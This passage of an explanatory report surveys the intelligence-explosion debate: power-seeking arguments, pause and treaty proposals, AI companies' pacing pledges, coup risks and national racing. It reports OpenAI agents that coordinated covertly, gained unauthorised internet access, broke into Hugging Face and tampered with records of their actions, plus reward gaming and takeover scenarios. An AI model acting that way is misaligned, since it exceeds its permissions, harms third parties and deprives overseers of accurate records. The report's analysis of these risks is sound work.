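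*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) criticizes Bostrom for never giving a measurable definition of intelligence. The criticism is fair, and the lack of a definition makes the first step hard to test, but the growth models described earlier partly avoid the problem by tracking research output instead.

### From useful to catastrophic

The main objection concerns the fourth step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that it does not follow that an AI system would pursue it, still less to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Bostrom's conclusion follows only if machines care about almost nothing except their goal.

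Defenders of the argument reply that training often produces goals that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models have a good grasp of what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

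A model's statements in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act while working on a task. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete computer security tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. These agents could surely have explained why breaking into a company is wrong. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most did no known harm.

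Still, METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, which is very different from seeking power over humanity. The incident refutes the idea that moral understanding guarantees good behaviour, but it does not supply the missing step in Bostrom's argument.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of that link. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it often predicts little, because it is not always possible to tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so the speed of progress matters. If progress is gradual, a misaligned system would face people and other AI systems of similar ability, and a bid for power would probably fail. An explosion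 could leave one system with no serious rivals. Bostrom's argument therefore gives good reason to fear a fast explosion under a single project, but it does not establish that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### Stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in his youth wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible, now wants nobody to build one. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which became a bestseller.

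They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that nobody knows what goals the numbers set by training encode. Evolution "trained" humans to seek high-calorie food, and humans later invented calorie-free sweeteners. In the same way, they expect a superintelligence to want strange things only loosely related to what its developers rewarded. Few of those things would require living people, and people would be using resources it could use. They expect it to win a conflict with people but do not claim to know how, just as a chess player can predict that he will lose to a much stronger program without being able to predict its moves. They add that developers could not learn from a failed first attempt, because nobody would survive it.

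None of this requires an intelligence explosion, though one would leave less time for warnings. The argument's weakest part is its certainty. Developers can test a model, retrain it and study its internal workings, while evolution involved no such inspection or correction. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a fix that works on a weak system may fail on one strong enough to escape correction. Their reply is a serious reason for caution, but it better supports the claim that superhuman AI may kill everyone than the claim that it would, which the book makes in its subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*.

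They propose an international treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and publishing research into more powerful AI methods would be illegal. If a country refused to comply and built a dangerous data centre, other countries should be prepared to destroy the data centre, even if that country had nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain may accept the risk of war, but someone who puts the chance at 5% would have to ask whether the strike might be more dangerous than the data centre.

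The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is less demanding and has attracted far more support. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include people who agree on very little else, among them Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Some legislators have since called for a ban as well.

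The statement's brevity made that coalition possible, but the text doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone could show that a superintelligence was safe without building something close to one. AI researchers have no theory comparable to the one Fermi's team had for the first nuclear reactor. The team measured the reaction as the pile grew and knew roughly when it would sustain itself. The lack of such a theory in AI is a reason for the ban, but also a reason to think it might last indefinitely. A larger gap is that the statement would prohibit superintelligence without mentioning the process that might lead to it. A company could automate all its research while its models were still legal, and an intelligence explosion might then take it from permitted to prohibited AI in months.

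Some campaigns call for a pause in AI development. In March 2023, the same institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the laboratories did not stop. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. The protest group PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands that spring, campaigns for a pause under an international treaty.

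### Who gains from a pause?

The best objection to all these demands, raised by Anthropic, is that a pause may help the least careful developer. If a company with a four-month lead stops for six months, it ends up two months behind. This is a strong argument against one careful company stopping alone, but Yudkowsky, Soares and the pause campaigners ask for rules that bind everyone.

Some developers might secretly break a universal rule. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, authorities could easily watch very large projects but would struggle to trace small ones that were secret from the start. For now, a treaty would be easier to enforce because training a leading model takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing required. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 41 in five years. A limit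 on chips would therefore have to tighten every year or be paired with a limit on research. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban publications, the part of their plan that would be hardest to enforce in a free society.

A university seminar handout, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs another argument against delay. According to this argument, society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early will take longer to succeed, so starting early gives people more time to prepare. Whatever its merits in 2014, the argument no longer supports going faster, because the large research effort already exists.

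A temporary pause by all the leading developers, with inspections, is much more feasible than a permanent ban. It would be worthwhile only if they used the time to solve a particular problem, such as how to check an AI system that is more capable than its inspectors.

### Steer

Chan, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors do not ask for a halt. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper comes from a programme on AI science and policy at the University of Cambridge. The paper appeared in the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI.

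Chan and colleagues warn that AI could improve faster than society can adapt, that people could lose control of it, and that the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another could fail. Those checks work only while no party can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A country could also attack first to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead.

The paper gives governments three priorities, to which the table adds the main difficulty with each.

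| Priority | Examples of measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast models improve; outside evaluators inside companies | Companies regard much of this information as a trade secret |
| Constraint | Limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period; ways to pause particular work in data centres; tools to verify agreements | A government could slow every company except a favoured one |
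| Adaptation | Emergency plans; medical defences; AI tools that help citizens to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI | Many safeguards take years to establish, perhaps longer than the explosion would last |

The paper itself warns about the favoured company and acknowledges several ways in which its fears might be exaggerated. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. AI could also help with safety research, and the checks on power might survive if rivals quickly acquired the same abilities.

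The paper's weak point is that it recommends brakes without saying when to use them. Any rule would need a trigger, such as a doubling in the pace of progress, but METR could not measure that precisely even from inside Anthropic. A regulator who relied on such an estimate would face a dispute that might last until it was too late for a brake to help.

The case for having AI developers report on their progress is much stronger than the case for any particular limit. A government needs this information whether it wants to stop an intelligence explosion, slow it or merely confirm that none is happening. Reports that might show rivals how to go faster should be sent to regulators and auditors in confidence rather than withheld.

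### Prepare

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that this would raise a series of "grand challenges" even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. They reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. People who hold that view think humanity will lose control for ever if developers fail, and that the AI can solve all the other problems if they succeed.

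Their concerns reflect longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are a key moral priority. Most bad decisions are eventually undone, because voters change their minds, rulers die and empires fall. Longtermists worry most about those that would last. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could make decisions permanent. A regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and replace its whole AI workforce with fresh copies at any time, so its officials would never waver or retire. Two countries could have machines enforce a treaty that neither could leave, even if both came to regret it. A country with a temporary lead could claim the resources of the solar system before others could reach them.

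They also worry about digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences. Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and companies have reasons to confuse the matter. A company that sells AI companions gains if they seem to have feelings, while one that sells AI workers gains if they deny having any. If people judge wrongly, they might create vast numbers of suffering beings and treat them as property, or give political rights to software that feels nothing. If each copy of a system had one vote, power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest.

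MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare by adopting AI tools that improve collective decisions and starting to design institutions for digital rights and property in space. They also want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving all these problems to a superintelligence, even if it would understand them better, because some opportunities will have gone by then. For example, rival powers might agree to share the benefits while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. This argument is convincing for agreements about power but less so for digital rights, where early rules might be based on ignorance and then prove hard to change, which is a danger that worries longtermists.

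"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" makes a bolder forecast than the case for preparing requires. It argues that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, so research effort will rise sharply once the two are of similar size. But more thinking does not bring proportionally more technology where experiments are slow or expensive, as the paper acknowledges for drug development and particle physics.

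### A forecast as a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* has probably introduced more people to the idea of an intelligence explosion than any technical paper. In its story, AI systems take over research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and staff later find signs that the newest system is misaligned. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its AI, which leaves a small committee in charge of the most powerful technology in history.

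AI 2027 persuades by being specific. Its dates, names and charts make an abstract risk easy to imagine. Vice-President J. D. Vance said in 2025 that he had read it. But each added detail also makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has a chance of about 11%. AI 2027 presents its story as one plausible course of events, but readers easily take it for a prediction.

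People can check precise dates, which they can't do with vaguer warnings. By Naam's comparison, OpenAI's systems have already fallen behind the scenario. The delay counts against the scenario's timetable but has little bearing on its central warning, that the pressure of a race might lead a company to ignore evidence of misalignment.

### Guard against a seizure of power

Even the happier ending of *AI 2027* concentrates enormous power in a very small group. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups*, also published in April 2025. They worry that a few people could use obedient AI to take over a country, a problem that perfect alignment would make worse.

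Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who draw on this work, explain that AI could remove that check if machines did those jobs and followed every command. Davidson and his co-authors describe two further routes. Insiders at an AI company could secretly train a system to be loyal to them, and it could pass this loyalty on to the successors it helped build, including those that a government or an army later used. Or the leaders of one project could keep the best systems to themselves and have the equivalent of millions of skilled strategists and hackers working for them.

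Under the safeguards proposed against these routes, developers would train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Independent auditors would search AI systems for secret loyalties. No person or office would have sole access to the most capable systems.

One reason for doubt is that a software-driven explosion would not by itself produce an army of robots. As long as armed forces consist mostly of people, soldiers can refuse orders, and a legislature can decide how quickly to automate the military. An early law on military AI is therefore one of the more practical proposals in the debate, since it does not depend on whether an explosion comes in two years or twenty.

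A more serious drawback of shared access is that the more people can use a system that designs weapons or breaks into computers, the more likely one of them is to misuse it. Davidson and his co-authors want several bodies, such as different branches of government and outside auditors, to be able to see and use such systems, but would not release them to everyone. This would help prevent a coup, though a spy could steal the system from any of the additional bodies.

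Guarding against a coup can also conflict with stopping an explosion. Spreading chips among many countries makes it harder for one government to dominate, but it gives inspectors more places to watch. A treaty authority that could shut down any large data centre would attract anyone who wanted to seize power. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would make such an authority less attractive to them, but the bodies that issued the signatures would still decide when the world's large AI chips stopped.

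## Why do the companies that warn of it also build towards it?

Some of the plainest warnings about an intelligence explosion come from the companies that might cause one. OpenAI has target dates for automating research. In the autumn of 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream that he expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says that its AI has reached the intern level and that it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day that its human researchers worked.

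OpenAI hopes that automated research will make advanced AI cheaper for everyone. It also expects an automated AI researcher to work on safety, for example by solving alignment or defending critical infrastructure. But it says these benefits do not make "rapid RSI" (recursive self-improvement) a goal worth pursuing, and that its staff "do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full RSI.

That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a system that can do safety research can also make the next model more capable. Computers can often measure gains in capability, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a very capable model is safe. Automation may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research, unless the company deliberately holds capability research back.

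In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, which it thinks is unlikely. AI might do most of the research while people choose the directions and judge the results, and Anthropic thinks events are heading there. Or AI might build its own successors. In that case, the models might solve alignment themselves, or today's rare flaws might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Anthropic says it is least certain about this part.

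Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, is more definite. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing that "closing the loop" is the core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet a month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants AI to do most of the research but not all of it. But people's share of the work can shrink a little with every model, and there is no obvious point at which this stops being acceptable.

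### The gentle version

The companies' leaders have also described this process as benign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had begun and that researchers' use of AI to build better AI was a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected the takeoff to feel gradual because each new wonder would soon become routine.

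Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that makes 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten. He rejected the idea that such AI would transform the world in days, because experiments take time and laws and human habits change slowly. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2025 that his company had begun to see its systems slowly improve themselves. He promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help each person pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with rivals who wanted to automate all valuable work. Outlook India quotes him defining superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way".

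Altman and Amodei may be right that the outside world would change slowly, but the obstacles that would slow that change, such as clinical trials and construction, are mostly outside the laboratory. Inside it, models could become too capable for their developers to check while daily life still seemed normal. Zuckerberg's promise to give everyone a copy of superintelligence would not slow its arrival or make it easier to control.

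### The case for leading

If the process might be so dangerous, why take part? Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest answer. It comes down to four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not any one company takes part.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how its builders go about it.
3. A careful company at the frontier can make the others more careful.
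4. This influence reduces the danger by more than the company's own work adds to it.

It follows that careful companies should build AI, and preferably lead. Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push its rivals to copy it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

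The premise that someone will build it anyway is convincing when one company considers stopping alone. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, the delay would be a few months at most. But the premise is much weaker for the leading companies as a group. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. When two companies do so much of the leading work, the arrival date depends partly on what each of them decides.

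Amodei's second premise is true of today's systems, whose behaviour depends on training, testing and safeguards, but it does not settle whether even the best builder would be careful enough. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and promises to stop if he comes to believe that Anthropic cannot build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong. Yudkowsky similarly decided about his own project in 2002 that being the most careful competitor did not make him careful enough.

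There is some good evidence that one company's caution can spread. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI quickly promised the same. Mowshowitz thinks that neither has fully delivered, because both also want to protect their intellectual property, but the promises were still better than nothing. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", so a company in third place could set many of the same examples while accelerating it less.

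The argument depends mostly on the last premise, and nobody has measured either side of the comparison. The field's history is not encouraging. Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI partly to rival Google, and in 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left it to found Anthropic, hoping to prioritize safety more. Both times, people who worried about a race responded by adding a competitor to it, and METR has since found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

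### When every company accepts the argument

Mowshowitz's general objection is that by racing to superintelligence to lead a race to the top, Anthropic induces others to run both races. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even among well-intentioned people. Suppose two companies care only about avoiding a catastrophe, and each believes it is the more careful one. The table gives the chance of catastrophe as either company would estimate it.

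| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4% | 15% |
| We race | 6% | 12% |

If its rival races, a company lowers the risk from 15% to 12% by joining in, because the more careful company might then finish ahead. Both companies reason this way, so both race, and the risk is 12% when it could have been 4%. They cannot both be the more careful one, so at least one is racing because it wrongly believes it is more careful.

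Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual name for such situations, but the example is not quite a prisoner's dilemma. In a true one, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Here, each company would rather hold back if it could see its rival doing so, since 4% is better than 6%. Reliable inspections would therefore be enough to end the race. But if winning also brought a fortune, a company might accept the two extra percentage points and race against a rival that had stopped, so inspections would have to come with penalties.

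Anthropic describes its position as the first kind. It said in June that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause needs agreed rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. Only the first would no longer apply if everyone joined a pause. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, which would show how much his case for building AI depends on rivals.

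### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories on the first day (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei, Pachocki, Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company.

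The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do so, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. This caution probably explains why so many senior people could sign it. Still, it is unusual for a chief executive and a rival's chief scientist to ask jointly for a way to slow their own industry.

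Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because studying the dangers of the weak models of the time was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

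He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators inside every leading company
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China

The middle step may be illegal, because competition law can bar competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also suggests checkpoints, at which a model that reached a certain level of capability could go no further until its developer showed that it had specific safety properties. Checkpoints would specify when to apply a brake, which Chan and colleagues did not. Someone would still have to decide which evidence is good enough, and current methods of looking inside models are limited.

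Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about an intelligence explosion, because the loop of AI improving AI runs on models inside the company.

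According to a September report by ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The Indian Express reported that President Trump and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips much of the industry depends on, disagreed with the call.

In November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, urged the industry to rethink the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely, according to Common Dreams. The argument for leading starts from that idea. Wang also opposed any "handover" of society to machines, and thought that a good future was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but noted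 that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that a government should make it do so. A laboratory head who rejects inevitability can no longer excuse himself by saying that his own choices make no difference.

### Promises and wishes

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, made the most specific commitments so far. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The company used the extra time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The table separates what the companies have done or promised from what they only hope for, and omits the voluntary White House accord of September.

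| Company | Steps taken and firm promises | Wishes and conditional promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators; initial training delayed; releases paused; a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve future ones | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies; a slowdown or pause if others verifiably join |
| OpenAI | Outside evaluators; continued public reports on progress towards recursive self-improvement | A legal duty for all companies to track that progress publicly; slowing or stopping if it finds the risk unacceptable |
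| Google DeepMind and xAI | Public support, without a pledge like Altman's | Musk's suggestion that companies could withhold new capabilities |
| Meta | One model delayed | Wang's call for the industry to change course |

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds its length of 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that a runaway loop would need six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

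A waiting period matters more as the loop gets faster, though. If a training run takes three months, an extra 14 days makes each round only about 15% longer. But the wait also sets a minimum length for each round, which keeps Ord's curves from becoming vertical. If training took no time and each round made the software 20% more efficient, a 14-day wait would allow 26 rounds a year, enough to make the software more than 100 times as efficient. A 90-day wait would allow four rounds, which would roughly double its efficiency. So a long wait could prevent the most extreme kind of explosion, but a 14-day wait would still allow a very fast one.

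The rule also has gaps, since older models can continue the research during the wait and safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. It adds that outsiders can't confirm the delay because they never saw the original training schedule.

OpenAI's experience shows another way a partial slowdown can fail. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concludes that chips remain valuable under any new control and will be put to other uses. A promise to delay one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

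### What the warnings are worth to the companies

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks, compared with 38 pages in the filing by Musk's SpaceX. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the length of Anthropic's risk section as almost 70,000 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

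Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors recursive self-improvement could lead models to copy their flaws into later models in ways "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capabilities could outpace safety.

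A risk section is weak evidence of what a company believes. Companies that go public routinely list every danger they can think of, partly because omitting one could expose them to lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

Talk of an intelligence explosion can help a company raise money by suggesting that today's revenue is tiny compared with what the winner will earn, and that investors who wait may miss their chance. It also supports requests for more computing power, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* interprets the June document this way. A reputation for caution attracts staff and customers, as Amodei's own account of the Race to the Top shows. Rules can also protect established companies. Brivael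 Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told readers of Amodei's November essay that such laws would let the leading companies write the rules and shut others out. That worry is fair when applied to expensive audits, but a waiting period mostly holds back whichever company is ahead.

The money also makes it harder to stop. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Up to $120.5 billion of this will go to Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so Musk, who endorsed the slowdown, also sells Anthropic the computing it needs to go faster. Such spending makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, which requires better models. In the example with two companies, this pressure could turn a willingness to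 stop together into a true prisoner's dilemma. Amodei seems aware of the pressure, since Quartz reports that he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in a January essay.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and listed this as a risk to investors. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay to the public as a safety measure. Tech Trenches emphasises this contrast, but both descriptions can be true, because a safety measure can cost the company money. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning the essay appeared, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the warning.

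None of this shows that the warnings are false, since a company can profit from saying something true. People with the opposite interest make claims too. Huang, for example, sells more chips if nobody slows down. The evidence has to come from people who gain less from the answer. METR, which Anthropic did not pay, found that the company's public report had understated the pace, which would be surprising if the company were trying to exaggerate. Academics such as Bengio, who do not need to raise money for Anthropic, share many of its fears.

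Commercial interest is a much better reason to doubt the companies' belief that their taking part makes the world safer. The founders are judging a belief on which their own wealth and influence depend. The belief is also harder to check than the pace of research, because evaluators can inspect what Anthropic does but not what its rivals would have done without it.

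## How do governments and political parties use the idea?

AI companies say they keep going partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Some people in Washington consider this the main reason to go faster. They see an intelligence explosion as a prize that one country will win, and they think the winner could dominate everyone else.

### A prize for one country

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. His argument has four steps:

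1. *AI takes over AI research.* By about 2027, a leading company's chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. In 2024 a few hundred people did this work at each leading laboratory.
2. *Progress explodes.* These AI researchers make ten years' worth of progress in algorithms in a year or less.
3. *The explosion spreads to weapons.* Superintelligent AI compresses a century of military progress into less than a decade.
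4. *A small lead becomes decisive.* A country that is one to three years ahead could defeat any rival. In a very fast explosion, a few months might be enough.

The essay *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* covers the first two steps. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) This half of the argument is fairly cautious, because Aschenbrenner assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. His rough timetable had AI speeding up the work by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 a year later, and at least 10 a year after that. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace by October 2026 fits the start of this timetable. But his conclusions about war depend on the tenfold speed-up, which nobody has yet observed.

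In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares the fourth step with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

However, the coalition fought with weapons that factories had already built and soldiers had trained to use. A country whose AI had designed such weapons a month ago wouldn't have them yet. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to supply them eventually, and suggests that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces sooner. A lead of a few months could be decisive if hacking is enough, but if victory requires new hardware, the rival has more time to respond and still has its nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could find and destroy those too, but his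 argument relies on better sensors and swarms of tiny drones, which would also have to be built.

Aschenbrenner did not expect the United States to win automatically. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and its spies could steal algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories. He also wanted a long lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check its AI, while a country two months ahead could not. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month pause would use up at least half the lead. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out that Aschenbrenner is himself an AI investor.

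The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a similar proposal that November. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what this report calls superintelligence. They wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project national priority for supplies.

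The recommendation does not mention an intelligence explosion or explain why being first would matter so much. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons, but the country could not use it to dictate to the Soviet Union. A short lead in AI would be worth far more only if it then grew quickly, as Aschenbrenner expects.

### When does racing make sense?

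A simple game between two states shows what the case for racing assumes. Each state can race towards superintelligence or hold back. Suppose leaders value the present balance of power at 0, domination by a rival at −50, and losing control of AI, which would harm both states equally, at −100. If only one state races, the chance of losing control is 10%, a figure *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses in its own example. If both race, they take less care and the chance rises to 15%; if they keep control, each is equally likely to win. All the numbers except the 10% are invented.

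The choice then depends on how much the leaders value dominating the other state. If they value it at 5, racing alone gives a 90% chance of gaining 5 and a 10% chance of losing 100, for an average of −5.5. The table gives the other results.

| Value of dominance | Our choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hold back | 0 | −55 |
| 5 | Race | −5.5 | −34 |
| 20 | Hold back | 0 | −55 |
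| 20 | Race | +8 | −28 |

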